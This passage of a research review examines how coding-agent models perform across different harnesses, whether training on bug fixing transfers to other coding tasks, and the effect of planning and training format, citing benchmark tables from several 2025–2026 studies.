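|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (starting model) | 80% | 63% | 28% |
| SWE-Lego | 84% | 16% | 71% |
| SERA | 62% | 66% | 49% |
| Nex-N1 | 101% | 52% | 31% |
| Qwen3-30B (starting model) | 106% | 110% | 56% |
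| Nebius | 93% | 72% | 41% |

Fine-tuned models retain a larger share of their score than their starting models in six of twelve comparisons, and a smaller share in the other six. Nebius best fits the argument that fine-tuning reduces this share, since it retains less than Qwen3-30B in all three harnesses. SWE-Lego fits it worst. On mini-SWE-agent it keeps 71 percent of its OpenHands score, while its starting model, Qwen3-32B, keeps 28 percent. Qwen3-32B therefore had trouble with mini-SWE-agent before the fine-tuning.

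Fine-tuned models still outperformed the models they were trained from in eleven of the twelve cases. The exception was SWE-Lego in OpenCode, which did worse than its starting model because of the parser. In OpenHands, fine-tuning added between 21.5 and 25.2 points. In the other harnesses it usually added less, sometimes as little as 6.4 points.

SWE-Lego gained more in mini-SWE-agent (29.6 points) than in the harness it trained in (23.6 points). One possible reason is that Qwen3-32B could barely work as an agent with only a shell before training, and that training on any successful runs taught it the general skill of searching, editing and testing until it had finished.

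A change of harness can also help a small model. In *Orchard*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model as a personal assistant for email, calendars and similar work. It completed 59.6 percent of its test tasks at least once in three attempts, and 73.9 percent when they ran it in ZeroClaw, a stronger harness.

### The planning hypothesis

Thangarajah and colleagues propose that a model learns planning habits in one harness that can hinder it in another. These habits include explicit planning, which means writing out a plan before changing any code. They also include implicit planning, which is the working pattern a harness imposes during the task, such as how finely the agent divides up the work, when it stops exploring and starts editing, and what it does after a failed test.

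An agent fixing the empty-date bug in Claude Code would use the planning phase to read the parser and the functions that call it, and write down a few steps, before editing the file. mini-SWE-agent doesn't separate planning from editing, so an agent there might change the parser with its third command. The hypothesis is that a model trained to imitate many runs with one pattern of planning and editing performs badly in a harness designed for another.

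Thangarajah and colleagues reason partly by elimination. All four harnesses run the same basic loop of action and result, so a model that can work in one should be able to work in the others, and planning is the most visible remaining difference. They acknowledge, however, that their design does not fully isolate planning from differences in tool schemas, parsers and the handling of long conversations.

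### Borrowed plans

One experiment tested how much a good plan helps by changing only the source of the plan. The harness was always Claude Code, and the model was always Qwen3-Coder-30B, which had not trained on any of the trajectories in the study.

| Who wrote the plan | Resolve rate |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B itself | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, a much larger relative | 49.2% |
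| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.2% or 56.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8% |

Opus has two scores because Claude Code can pass small subtasks to other models, and the higher score comes from runs that allowed this. Sonnet scored the same either way. It beat the more capable Opus by two to four points. Thangarajah and colleagues suggest that Sonnet's plans may suit a small model better, but reruns of a single agent can also differ by that much.

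A borrowed plan can thus add 15 points, but the gain may come much more from a better diagnosis of the bug than from better planning habits. The planner could spend up to 500 turns exploring the repository, as long as it did not change the code, and a strong model can often find the cause of the bug in that time. If it then writes "in `parse_date`, return nothing when the text is empty" in the plan, the smaller model only has to make that change. Testing plans that lay out the order of work but omit the cause and location of the bug would separate the two effects.

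The experiment also never changes the harness, so it can't show directly that poor planning causes the losses when an agent moves to a different one. Thangarajah and colleagues' claim that 15 points is more than those losses is only partly right. It is more than SWE-Lego's 8.4-point drop from OpenHands to Claude Code, but less than seven of the twelve drops in their own comparison.

In a smaller but more direct test, Nebius and Nex-N1 each scored 1.8 to 2.4 points higher in both Claude Code and OpenCode when asked to write their own plan before starting work. Planning therefore helps a little in these harnesses, but most of the loss remains.

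### Training on 576 planned runs

If planning habits are the obstacle, learning to plan well should make a model steadier. Thangarajah and colleagues ran GLM-4.7, a large open model, in Claude Code on bug reports that did not overlap with SWE-bench Verified. The model first wrote a plan and then carried it out. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B on the 576 runs that fixed the bug.

They then tested the result in the same version of Claude Code, a newer version, and two harnesses not used in this training.

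| Harness | Before, no plan | After, no plan | Before, own plan | After, own plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 2.0.76 (used in training) | 42.8% | 52.8% | 48.2% | 55.8% |
| Claude Code 2.1.73 | not tested | 54.6% | not tested | 57.2% |
| OpenCode | 46.0% | 47.6% | 47.4% | 49.4% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 35.4% | 39.2% | 37.2% | 42.4% |

The newer version of Claude Code had different tool schemas and turn management, yet the model did slightly better in it than in the older one. The model evidently had not just memorized the details of the older version.

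The evidence from the other two harnesses is weaker. Thangarajah and colleagues report gains of 3.4 points in OpenCode and 7.0 in mini-SWE-agent, but these compare the trained model with a plan to the untrained model without one. When both models were tested under the same condition, training added 1.6 or 2.0 points in OpenCode, 3.8 or 5.2 in mini-SWE-agent, and 10.0 or 7.6 in Claude Code, depending on whether they had a plan. Scores rose in every comparison, which is encouraging, but the gains in OpenCode are small enough to be due to chance.

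The training also did not make the model's scores more consistent across harnesses. Without plans, the spread of its scores in Claude Code 2.0.76, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent grew from 10.6 points before training to 13.6 afterwards. Thangarajah and colleagues had treated that kind of widening as the sign of a model tied to its training harness. Their model improved in every harness, and most in the one it was trained in, much like Nebius's model.

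It is also unclear whether the model learned to plan. When Thangarajah and colleagues trained it only on the planning phases of the 576 runs, it scored 53.8 percent in Claude Code without writing a plan, slightly above the version trained on whole runs. They take this as evidence that the model learned to plan implicitly. But these phases average about 25 turns each, during which the model searches and reads code with Claude Code's own tools, and practice with those tools could produce the same gain. Training on an equal amount of text from ordinary successful runs would show whether the plans matter, and the researchers list this experiment as future work.

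### Models as their developers release them

All of the evidence so far concerns small open models. Stronger models, and recent small ones used as their developers released them, mostly lose little performance when they move to a different harness.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three harnesses, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands, on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, an extension of Terminal-Bench. Qwen solved 48 percent of the tasks in Goose and 50 percent in each of the other two. MiniMax solved 38 percent in Goose and 46 percent in each of the others. The difference between any two harnesses for the same model was therefore 0 to 8 percentage points. The counts of solved tasks given elsewhere in the paper are slightly lower than these percentages imply, and would make the largest difference 10 points.

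The experiment has 50 tasks, each worth 2 percentage points, which is too few to show that the harness makes no difference. For MiniMax, the 95 percent interval for the loss in Goose runs from 0 to 18 points.

The harnesses differed more in how the agents failed. When an agent in Goose got stuck, it usually stopped without submitting a wrong answer. In OpenHands it more often submitted a plausible but faulty solution or used up its turns, and in OpenCode it was more likely to run out of time. Both models showed these tendencies, which suggests that a harness can shape an agent's behavior without any training.

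Vats and Golev also report that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens as Goose per solved task. They list differences in token accounting as a likely contributor to the gap. One sign of this is that Goose's figure for Qwen works out to roughly 750 tokens per turn, which seems too few for a harness that has to send its instructions and the conversation history with every request.

### Harness changes compared with reruns

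A much larger experiment by Liu and Han puts tighter bounds on the differences. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, then repeated many of the runs unchanged. The repeats show how much of an apparent harness effect is normal variation between runs.

The first experiment used the 45 SWE-bench Verified tasks that annotators had rated hardest. Between two identical runs, a median of 13 percent of the tasks changed between solved and unsolved. The median was also 13 percent when only the harness changed, and 26 percent when only the model changed. Agents also edited about the same files after a change of harness as after a rerun.

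Four of the models also attempted 445 easier tasks from the same benchmark, enough to detect a difference of about 5 points. In eight of twelve comparisons between two harnesses, the data rule out a difference of more than 5 points. The four exceptions all involve OpenCode with one of the two smallest models.

Claude Opus 5.5 is an especially informative case because Anthropic makes both the model and Claude Code. It solved 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 hard tasks in three runs in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On the easier tasks, it did about 2 points better in Claude Code, but that difference could be due to chance. If Anthropic does train its models in Claude Code, as Ronacher suspects, this has had little effect on how many bugs Opus 5.5 can fix in other harnesses.

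Qwen3.8-27B showed the clearest loss, solving 78.2 percent of the easier tasks in Claude Code and 70.1 percent in OpenCode. The likely cause is how the harnesses handle long responses. Both limit the length of a single response, but only Claude Code asked the model to continue after cutting one off. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended at the limit, and all but one of them failed. Raising the limit on the affected tasks increased successful attempts from 86 to 99 out of 146, which supports this explanation but does not fully confirm it.

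Other differences between harnesses were not consistent across sets of tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 of the 45 hard tasks in each of two runs in OpenCode, but 21 and 20 in mini-SWE-agent, an average gap of 14 percentage points. On the easier tasks, the gap was less than 2 points.

Costs varied more than scores between harnesses. Opus 5.5 cost 8 percent more in its most expensive harness than in its cheapest, but GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in tasks solved. The cost depends on how much text the harness sends at each step, how much history it keeps and how many steps the model takes. DeepSeek-V4-Flash used the most tokens in mini-SWE-agent, even though that harness has by far the shortest instructions, because the model took 141 steps there, compared with 104 in Claude Code.

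Two of the models Liu and Han tested have 27 and 35 billion parameters, about the same as the fine-tuned models whose scores fell so much. Qwen3.6-35B stayed between 66.6 and 71.5 percent in all three harnesses on the easier tasks, so size alone doesn't explain why SERA or Nebius is fragile. The newer Qwen models are much stronger, and their developer may also have trained them on agent runs from many harnesses. Either could explain the difference, but no published comparison separates the two.

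### Training in many harnesses at once

DeepSeek (2026) trained DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with reinforcement learning in several harnesses, including several versions of Claude Code, and merged models from different runs before continuing. It then tested the finished model in eight configurations, with the same tasks and settings in each.

| Harness | DeepSWE 1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 74.2% | 90.3% |
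| DeepSeek Harness, minimal mode | 72.6% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek Harness, standard mode | 70.5% | 85.8% |
| Claude Code | 69.8% | 88.0% |
| DeepSeek Harness, code-writing mode | 67.6% | 85.8% |
| Pi | 66.2% | 86.1% |
| Codex | 65.6% | 84.1% |
| OpenCode | 65.5% | 85.0% |

The worst configuration scored 88 percent as high as the best on DeepSWE and 93 percent as high on Terminal-Bench. Four versions of Claude Code differed by at most 1.4 points on either benchmark. This is consistent with *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, which tested one fixed model with 35 releases of the Qwen Code harness. According to Liu and Han's summary, scores did not improve significantly across those releases, while token use nearly doubled.

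DeepSeek says its model's steady performance across harnesses is "consistent with" the variety of its training data. This caution is appropriate because DeepSeek does not report the same test for the starting model or for a version trained in only one harness.

Most of the harnesses in the test were also familiar to the model. DeepSeek's training curves cover Claude Code, OpenCode, Pi and all three modes of its own harness. They do not include mini-SWE-agent or Codex, but mini-SWE-agent works much like the minimal mode of DeepSeek's harness, since both give the model a single shell tool. Codex is therefore the best test of an unfamiliar harness, though DeepSeek adapted the tool schemas there too. The model scored about the same in Codex as in OpenCode and Pi, which it had trained in. This result is mildly encouraging for unfamiliar harnesses, but it is only one case.

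Training a model in a harness also doesn't guarantee that it will score well there. On DeepSWE, OpenCode came last, almost 9 points behind mini-SWE-agent, but on Liu and Han's hard tasks, the same model did far better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. Because the ranking can reverse even for one model, some of the difference must come from the tasks, the settings or chance.

Nex-N1 is the main evidence against relying on varied training data. Its developers trained it on many formats, and it did as well in Claude Code as in OpenHands, but it retained only 52 percent of its OpenHands score in OpenCode and 31 percent in mini-SWE-agent. Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that mixing harnesses in the training data is not sufficient. Nex-N1 is only one model, though, and variety may have failed to help because its training formats did not resemble OpenCode's tools or a bare shell. It is also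 far smaller than DeepSeek's model and learned by imitation, whereas DeepSeek added reinforcement learning on a very large scale.

To measure the effect of training in varied harnesses, researchers could train one copy of a model in a single harness and another in five, with the same tasks and the same amount of computation, then test both in a sixth harness that neither was trained in. If the second copy's performance dropped less, that would show that varied training helps a model in new harnesses, not only in those it was trained in.

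### A 30-point gap for a frontier model

Even the strongest models can perform much worse when a harness changes what they remember. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which an agent has to discover the rules and the goal for itself. It isn't a coding test, but the agent works through many steps and has to build on what it learned earlier. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results published in November 2026 by ARC Prize, the organization behind the test. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent in a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent in the standard one.

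ARC Prize had described the two set-ups in September, when it tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted one also preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations so that earlier work stays available. The gap depended on how much reasoning the model could do:

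| Reasoning effort | Standard | Adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

More reasoning helped considerably in the standard harness but made no difference in the adapted one, where scores were already close to 100 percent. Perhaps a model that has lost its earlier reasoning must work out the rules again from its notes, and does this better with more effort. The adapted harness was also cheaper at each of these effort levels. At maximum effort, the test cost about $17,300, compared with $26,100 in the standard harness.

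OpenAI had found a similar effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining reasoning and turning on compaction tripled the model's score.

These results are consistent with two explanations. OpenAI may have trained its models with their earlier reasoning available, which would make a harness that removes it unfamiliar. Or the standard harness may just remove useful information, which would make any agent do worse, whatever its training. Training a model to rely on its own notes and then testing it in both set-ups would help to separate these explanations. If the model still did much worse in the standard harness, lost information would be the more likely cause. The figures for GPT-6.2 Astra may also come from different effort levels, as the best two scores for GPT-6 Astra did.

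## Whether training on bug fixing carries over to other coding tasks

*Hybrid-Gym* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which more than 70 percent of real prompts to coding agents asked for software work other than bug fixing. Yet developers of open coding agents mostly train them to resolve repository issues, and many report little besides SWE-bench scores. This training should improve a model's other coding if it makes the model better at programming, but if it only teaches a routine of searching, editing and testing, the gains may not extend beyond that routine.

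Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, a study from JetBrains Research, compared seven public models with the models they started from. Other teams had trained all seven to resolve issues. Three of the new tests come from Django, which supplies 46 percent of SWE-bench Verified, so these models should have had an advantage. Each test uses the same 359 methods (functions that belong to a class):

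- In method generation, the model receives a description of the method, its first line and the rest of the file, and writes the method.
- In method completion, it receives the file up to about halfway through the method, with no description, and writes the rest.
- In program repair, it receives a file with one broken method and the resulting test errors, and rewrites that method.

The result counts as correct if it passes Django's own tests. The fourth test is 341 recent problems from LiveCodeBench. In all four tests, the models had no harness; they saw one prompt and gave one answer.

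### Seven models before and after

The table shows the percentage solved, with the change from the starting model in brackets.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Repair | Completion | Generation | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (starting model) | 7.0 | 47.4 | 60.2 | 64.1 | 28.2 |
| OpenHands LM 32B | 37.2 | 13.9 (−33.4) | 48.8 (−11.4) | 66.6 (+2.5) | 25.8 (−2.3) |
| Skywork-SWE | 38.0 | 41.8 (−5.6) | 57.7 (−2.5) | 68.8 (+4.7) | 27.3 (−0.9) |
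| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 40.2 | 40.1 (−7.2) | 55.2 (−5.0) | 66.6 (+2.5) | 25.2 (−2.9) |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | 34.4 | 40.7 (−6.7) | 58.2 (−2.0) | 67.4 (+3.3) | 29.6 (+1.5) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B (starting model) | 1.8 | 17.8 | 51.0 | 52.9 | 15.2 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | 19.0 | 15.0 (−2.8) | 41.2 (−9.8) | 54.9 (+2.0) | 17.3 (+2.1) |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | 15.2 | 1.7 (−16.2) | 2.2 (−48.8) | 5.9 (−47.1) | 6.7 (−8.5) |
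| Qwen3-32B (starting model) | 23.0 | 46.8 | 43.5 | 67.4 | 61.0 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | 42.2 | 51.3 (+4.5) | 44.3 (+0.8) | 67.7 (+0.3) | 60.1 (−0.9) |

All seven models gained between 13 and 33 points on SWE-bench Verified, but scores fell in 18 of the 28 other comparisons. Six of the seven models improved at writing a method from a description, while six got worse at completion and six got worse at repair. The decline in repair is especially surprising because repair is the closest of the four other tasks to what the models had trained on.

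The study is stronger evidence that the models did not improve in general than that they got worse. Each score comes from a single run and has a margin of error of about 5 points either way, so most of the individual changes could be noise. The count of 18 losses could also be due to chance, since 28 coin tosses come out at least that uneven nearly one time in five. The comparisons also share starting models, so if Qwen2.5-Coder-32B happened to score too high on repair, all four models trained from it would seem to have gotten worse.

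### Lost format or lost skill

A model can fail a new test because it can no longer solve the problem, which *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) calls catastrophic forgetting. It can also fail because of format specialization, in which it gives a good solution but keeps using the format of its training task, which the test doesn't accept. Format specialization often happens early in fine-tuning and may leave the model's deeper knowledge intact.

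Shibaev and colleagues compared each Django answer before and after training. Across all seven pairs of models, the share of correct answers fell from 52.4 to 43.1 percent. Of the answers that went from right to wrong, 47.2 percent had the wrong indentation or were in a form the test software could not run. The rest failed for other reasons, such as a wrong result or a syntax error.

This seems to mean that about half the damage was lost skill, but the true share is probably smaller, because any retraining changes which problems a model solves. On method generation, SWE-agent-LM-32B solved 239 methods and its starting model solved 230, with 213 in common. By these totals, training gained 26 methods and lost 17, and the 17 count as regressions even though the model improved overall. (The paper mentions only 11 newly solved methods, which doesn't fit its other figures.) Format failures have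 fewer gains to offset them, so they make up more of the net loss than of the regressions.

SWE-agent-LM-7B and OpenHands LM 32B also account for about 87 percent of the net loss, and they are the two models that Shibaev and colleagues found sometimes failed to follow the instructions. The other five lost an average of 1.6 points per Django test. Four of those five did worse on both completion and repair, which may reflect a small loss of skill, but the data are too noisy to establish that.

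### A model that works only in its harness

SWE-agent-LM-7B shows how severe a format loss can be. It was trained on runs from the SWE-agent harness, and Shibaev and colleagues tested it on method generation with and without that harness. In the harness, the model received the file's path but not its contents, and had ten steps to open the file, add the method and submit the result.

| Model | In the harness, 10 steps | Without a harness |
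|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.0% | 52.9% |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | 24.5% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 8.6% | 64.1% |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 39.6% | 66.6% |

Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model could write about half of the methods when given the file, but none through the harness. After training, it completed a quarter of them through the harness and almost none when given the file. A developer who ran only one of these tests would see either the improvement or the decline, but not both.

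Without the harness, the trained model still wrapped its code in the tags it had learned to use there. Because of these tags, the test software could not run the trained model's code for 113 methods that the starting model had gotten right. Indentation errors affected another 54 methods. The trained model solved 169 fewer methods than the starting model in total, so format errors could explain nearly all of the drop if the starting model had also gotten most of those 54 right.

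The 32-billion-parameter version, trained on data from the same source, learned to use the harness and still gave a plain answer when asked for one. Shibaev and colleagues suggest that a larger model may have more capacity to keep the two formats separate.

The ten-step limit lowers all the harness scores. With 75 steps, SWE-agent-LM-32B solved 63.5 percent, about the same as its starting model solved without a harness. The training therefore taught it to do through many tool calls what the starting model could already do when given the file. This is useful because a real user's agent has to find the file itself, but it is not evidence of better programming. The researchers did not run the other three models with 75 steps.

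A model that has lost an output format can regain it with little training. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (Chung, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that writes mathematical proofs in the programming language Lean. Its starting model made tool calls correctly 89.4 percent of the time, but after training on 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics, it had almost completely stopped making valid ones. Fine-tuning on just 100 recorded runs, in which the model searched a library of theorems, raised its score on a general test of tool calling to 83.8 percent. Those runs contained none of the tools in the test, so the model must have kept most of the ability. SWE-agent-LM-7B has the opposite problem, since it makes tool calls where it should answer plainly. Fine-tuning it on a small number of plain answers might fix this in the same way.

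A fine-tuned model can also score lower on a test because its answers no longer fit the expected format, even if it has kept its knowledge. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a paper on training models to reason in Greek, reports that fine-tuned models seemed to lose 3.0 points on commonsense questions. On the same questions with a constrained answer format, they gained 1.7 points.

### Training on one Django task at a time

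The seven public models differ in their data and training methods, so Shibaev and colleagues also fine-tuned the two Qwen2.5-Coder models themselves, using 3,180 examples of one Django task. They then tested the models on all three tasks and LiveCodeBench. To prevent overlap, they kept related classes together in either the training or the test data. The table shows the change in points from the starting model.

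| Size and training task | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, generation | +7.0 | −5.6 | −4.5 | −5.3 |
| 32B, completion | +2.0 | +14.5 | −22.8 | −2.9 |
| 32B, repair | +5.0 | −3.4 | +8.9 | −2.6 |
| 7B, generation | +5.3 | −0.8 | −2.0 | +1.2 |
| 7B, completion | −33.2 | +13.1 | −16.4 | −0.3 |
| 7B, repair | +2.8 | +0.3 | +23.1 | −0.3 |

Training improved performance on the trained task in all six cases, but on other tasks in only 5 of 18 comparisons. Even though the training code came from the same project and was in the same language, the models sometimes did far worse when the task changed. The largest losses came from training on completion, which teaches a model to output only the second half of a method. That output is useless when the test requires a whole method, and Shibaev and colleagues attribute the 7B model's low scores to this.

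Repair training fits the pattern least well, since it improved generation at both sizes. Both tasks require writing a complete method, so the format carried over, and some skill may have too. The researchers used one ordinary training recipe without trying to optimize it, and mixing in other kinds of examples might have avoided many of the losses.

### The one model that mostly improved

DeepSWE-Preview did best of the seven public models, with gains on three of the four other tests. It is the only one trained by reinforcement learning alone. According to Together AI, which helped develop it, the training used 4,500 tasks from R2E-Gym and took six days on 64 processors. The model's documentation, *DeepSWE Preview*, attributes a gain of about 20 points on SWE-bench Verified to 200 steps of this training.

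These results don't establish that reinforcement learning preserves other skills better than imitation does, because DeepSWE-Preview is also the only one of the seven models that started from Qwen3-32B, a newer model trained to reason before answering. Its gains are small too, the largest being 16 methods on repair. The nearest comparison is R2EGym-32B-Agent, which learned by imitation on tasks from the same collection and lost 6.7 points on repair, but it started from Qwen2.5-Coder. Training Qwen3-32B on the same tasks by both methods would separate the effect of the training method from that of the starting model.

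### Other tasks inside a harness

All seven models are agents, and most of the JetBrains tests took away their tools. Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig (2025), in *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments*, compared issue-trained models on two other agentic tasks. In SWT-Bench, the agent reads a bug report and writes a test that exposes the bug. In Commit-0, it builds a whole library. These are the results for models trained from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B:

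| Training data | SWE-bench Verified | SWT-Bench Lite | Commit-0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.0% | 9.4% | 6.6% |
| SWE-Gym | 20.6% | 3.3% | 7.2% |
| R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| SWE-smith | 40.2% | 13.8% | 7.5% |

The last two rows correspond to R2EGym-32B-Agent and SWE-agent-LM-32B in the JetBrains study. All three models became slightly better at building libraries. Two of them lost about two thirds of their ability to write tests, even though this task also starts from a bug report and needs the same tools. A model trained only on bug reports followed by fixes may fix the bug when it should write a test that exposes it. The SWE-smith model improved on both tasks, so training on issues doesn't always make a model worse at writing tests.

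Xie and colleagues report somewhat higher Commit-0 scores for the same models, with gains in every case. They also replaced bug fixing with simpler tasks to investigate what a model learns from such training. In one task, the agent receives a short description of a function, finds that function in the repository and writes a comment there.

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B resolved 12.8 percent of SWE-bench Verified after training on 500 runs of the search task, compared with 10.6 percent after training on 491 runs of real issue fixing. Training on the search task also led to better scores on writing tests, though both scores were very low (3.0 and 0.7 percent). Much of what a small model gains from training on issues therefore seems to be the ability to navigate a repository and edit the right file.

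The form of the training runs strongly affected the results. When the agent stated its plan in a message instead of writing it into the file, the benefit for bug fixing fell sharply. Runs recorded from OpenAI's o3-mini made the trained model worse, because o3-mini often put its reasoning and its tool calls in separate turns, and the trained model learned to reason without ever calling a tool. Joining the turns made the same runs useful. Xie and colleagues measured these effects on 50 of the easier SWE-bench tasks, so the direction of the effects is more reliable than their size.

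### Reports of wider gains

Several studies have found that training on software tasks improves performance on other tasks. In the best known, *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on real bug fixes from GitHub. The model received a bug report and the full text of the relevant files, reasoned about them and wrote its edits in a single reply, so it was not acting as an agent during training. The reward was −1 for a reply in the wrong format and otherwise ranged from 0 to 1, depending on how closely the reply's text matched the developer's fix.

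For comparison, they fine-tuned the same starting model on worked solutions to issues, mixed with general coding and conversation data. They then tested all three models on tasks other than fixing issues.

| Test | Starting model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (short functions) | 76.2 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (using libraries), two versions | 28.4, 29.1 | 25.7, 24.3 | 28.4, 29.1 |
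| CRUXEval (predicting what code does), two versions | 60.5, 61.9 | 68.4, 75.1 | 71.6, 75.5 |
| MATH, strict answer format | 63.2 | 54.0 | 73.7 |
| MATH, lenient answer format | 70.9 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86.5 | 85.3 | 86.8 |

Reinforcement learning lowered none of these scores, in clear contrast to the JetBrains results. But the gains in writing code were small, at 3.7 points on short functions and none on code that uses libraries. The large gains were in working out what a given program does, and imitation also produced most of those.

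Answer format explains much of the mathematics result. Under strict scoring, which counts an answer only if it follows the requested format, reinforcement learning seems to add 10.5 points. Under lenient scoring, it adds 2.8. The imitation model loses 9.2 points under strict scoring but gains 0.8 under lenient scoring. Wei and colleagues conclude that imitation made the model worse on average, but this depends on the scoring. Across the five subject areas, the imitation model lost an average of 1.3 points with strict mathematics scoring and gained 0.7 with lenient scoring.

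Even the improvement at bug fixing came partly from learning to format edits correctly. The starting model wrote correctly formatted edits for only 12.2 percent of tasks, and reinforcement learning raised this to 95.6 percent. The share of bugs fixed in one attempt, with the right files supplied, rose from 5.4 to 34.8 percent. The share of well-formed edits that worked therefore fell from 44 to 36 percent. This drop doesn't show that the model became less skilled, because the starting model may have managed the format mostly on easy bugs. Without any training, sampling the starting model 20 times and discarding malformed edits raised the share of bugs it fixed to 16.6 percent.

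*daVinci-Env* (2026) reports much larger gains from fine-tuning two Qwen2.5 models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, to imitate successful issue-fixing runs by GLM-4.7. On HumanEval, the smaller model's score rose from 61.4 to 90.5 percent and the larger model's from 66.8 to 76.3 percent. Both models also improved in mathematics and science.

These starting models had only been pretrained, whereas most of the models in the JetBrains study started from versions that had also been trained to follow instructions. Almost any good examples of answering requests should help a model that has only been pretrained do better on a test that asks for answers. The 32B model also ended up 14 points ahead of the 72B model on HumanEval, which is odd because the larger model was better at fixing bugs. That would be easier to explain if the scores partly reflect how the models present their answers.

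### A much larger model

The strongest evidence of transfer between agentic tasks comes from a model far larger than these. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, by reinforcement learning on 1,000 repository tasks and 700 terminal tasks. The reward was the share of required checks that an attempt passed, or zero if the attempt broke anything in the repository that had worked before.

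| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE (new features) | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon (complete systems) | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% |

(The DeepSWE benchmark is unrelated to DeepSWE-Preview.) The smallest gain was on SWE-bench Pro, which has the same format as the repository tasks in training. The largest was on SWE-Marathon, whose tasks take hours and had no counterpart in training, though this gain amounts to four more tasks out of 20. *Socratic-SWE* (2026) reports a similar result from a smaller experiment, in which training on self-generated software tasks raised a model's Terminal-Bench 2.0 score by 4.5 points, which is also four tasks.

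Each of Mehta and colleagues' results after training comes from a single run, and two of the scores before training come from other organizations' tests. Their employer, Surge AI, built the training tasks, so it has an interest in showing that they work. Still, chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. Across the benchmarks released after the training data was collected, a pooled difference this large would arise by chance about 4 times in 1,000.

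Mehta and colleagues also compared the two models' runs on tasks that only the trained one solved. One task listed 20 requirements for a web framework. The untrained model built almost everything but put two functions in the wrong place, and so failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model put them where the specification said. The researchers conclude that "a way of finishing work" carried over, rather than knowledge of particular subjects. Because they chose tasks where only the trained model succeeded, the examples illustrate this conclusion better than they test it.

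### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they trained different models and measured different things.

| Study | Starting models | Training | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shibaev and colleagues | Seven comparisons, 7–32B | Imitation in six, reinforcement learning in one | Mostly single answers |
| Wei and colleagues | 70B, already follows instructions | Reinforcement learning on single replies | Single answers |
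| *daVinci-Env* | 32B and 72B, pretraining only | Imitation of agent runs | Single answers |
| Mehta and colleagues | 1,000B, already a strong coding agent | Reinforcement learning on agent runs | Agent tasks |

The effect of model size has the most direct support, because the two SWE-agent-LM models were trained on data from the same source and only the smaller one lost its plain-answer format. The starting model plausibly matters too, since a model that can't yet answer in a usable form has much to gain from any training, while one that already can may lose that ability. Reinforcement learning looks better than imitation in these studies, but in most of them the models trained with it were also newer or larger.

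Mehta and colleagues show that an already strong agent can get better at many kinds of agentic work at once. But they did not test Kimi K2.7 Code on plain requests such as finishing a half-written method, where most of the JetBrains models did worse.

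## How reinforcement learning environments shape performance in new ones

Kimi K2.7 Code got better at many kinds of agentic work after reinforcement learning on 1,700 coding and terminal tasks. Other agents have improved greatly in the environment they trained in and gotten worse elsewhere. An environment here is the simulated setting where an agent acts during training and the rule that scores its attempts. Developers can build only a limited number of environments, so they need to know which ones make an agent more capable in settings it has never seen.

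### Learning from a group of attempts

Many of the experiments on this question use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task. Each attempt i gets a reward r_i. GRPO turns the reward into an advantage, which measures how much better the attempt did than the rest of its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

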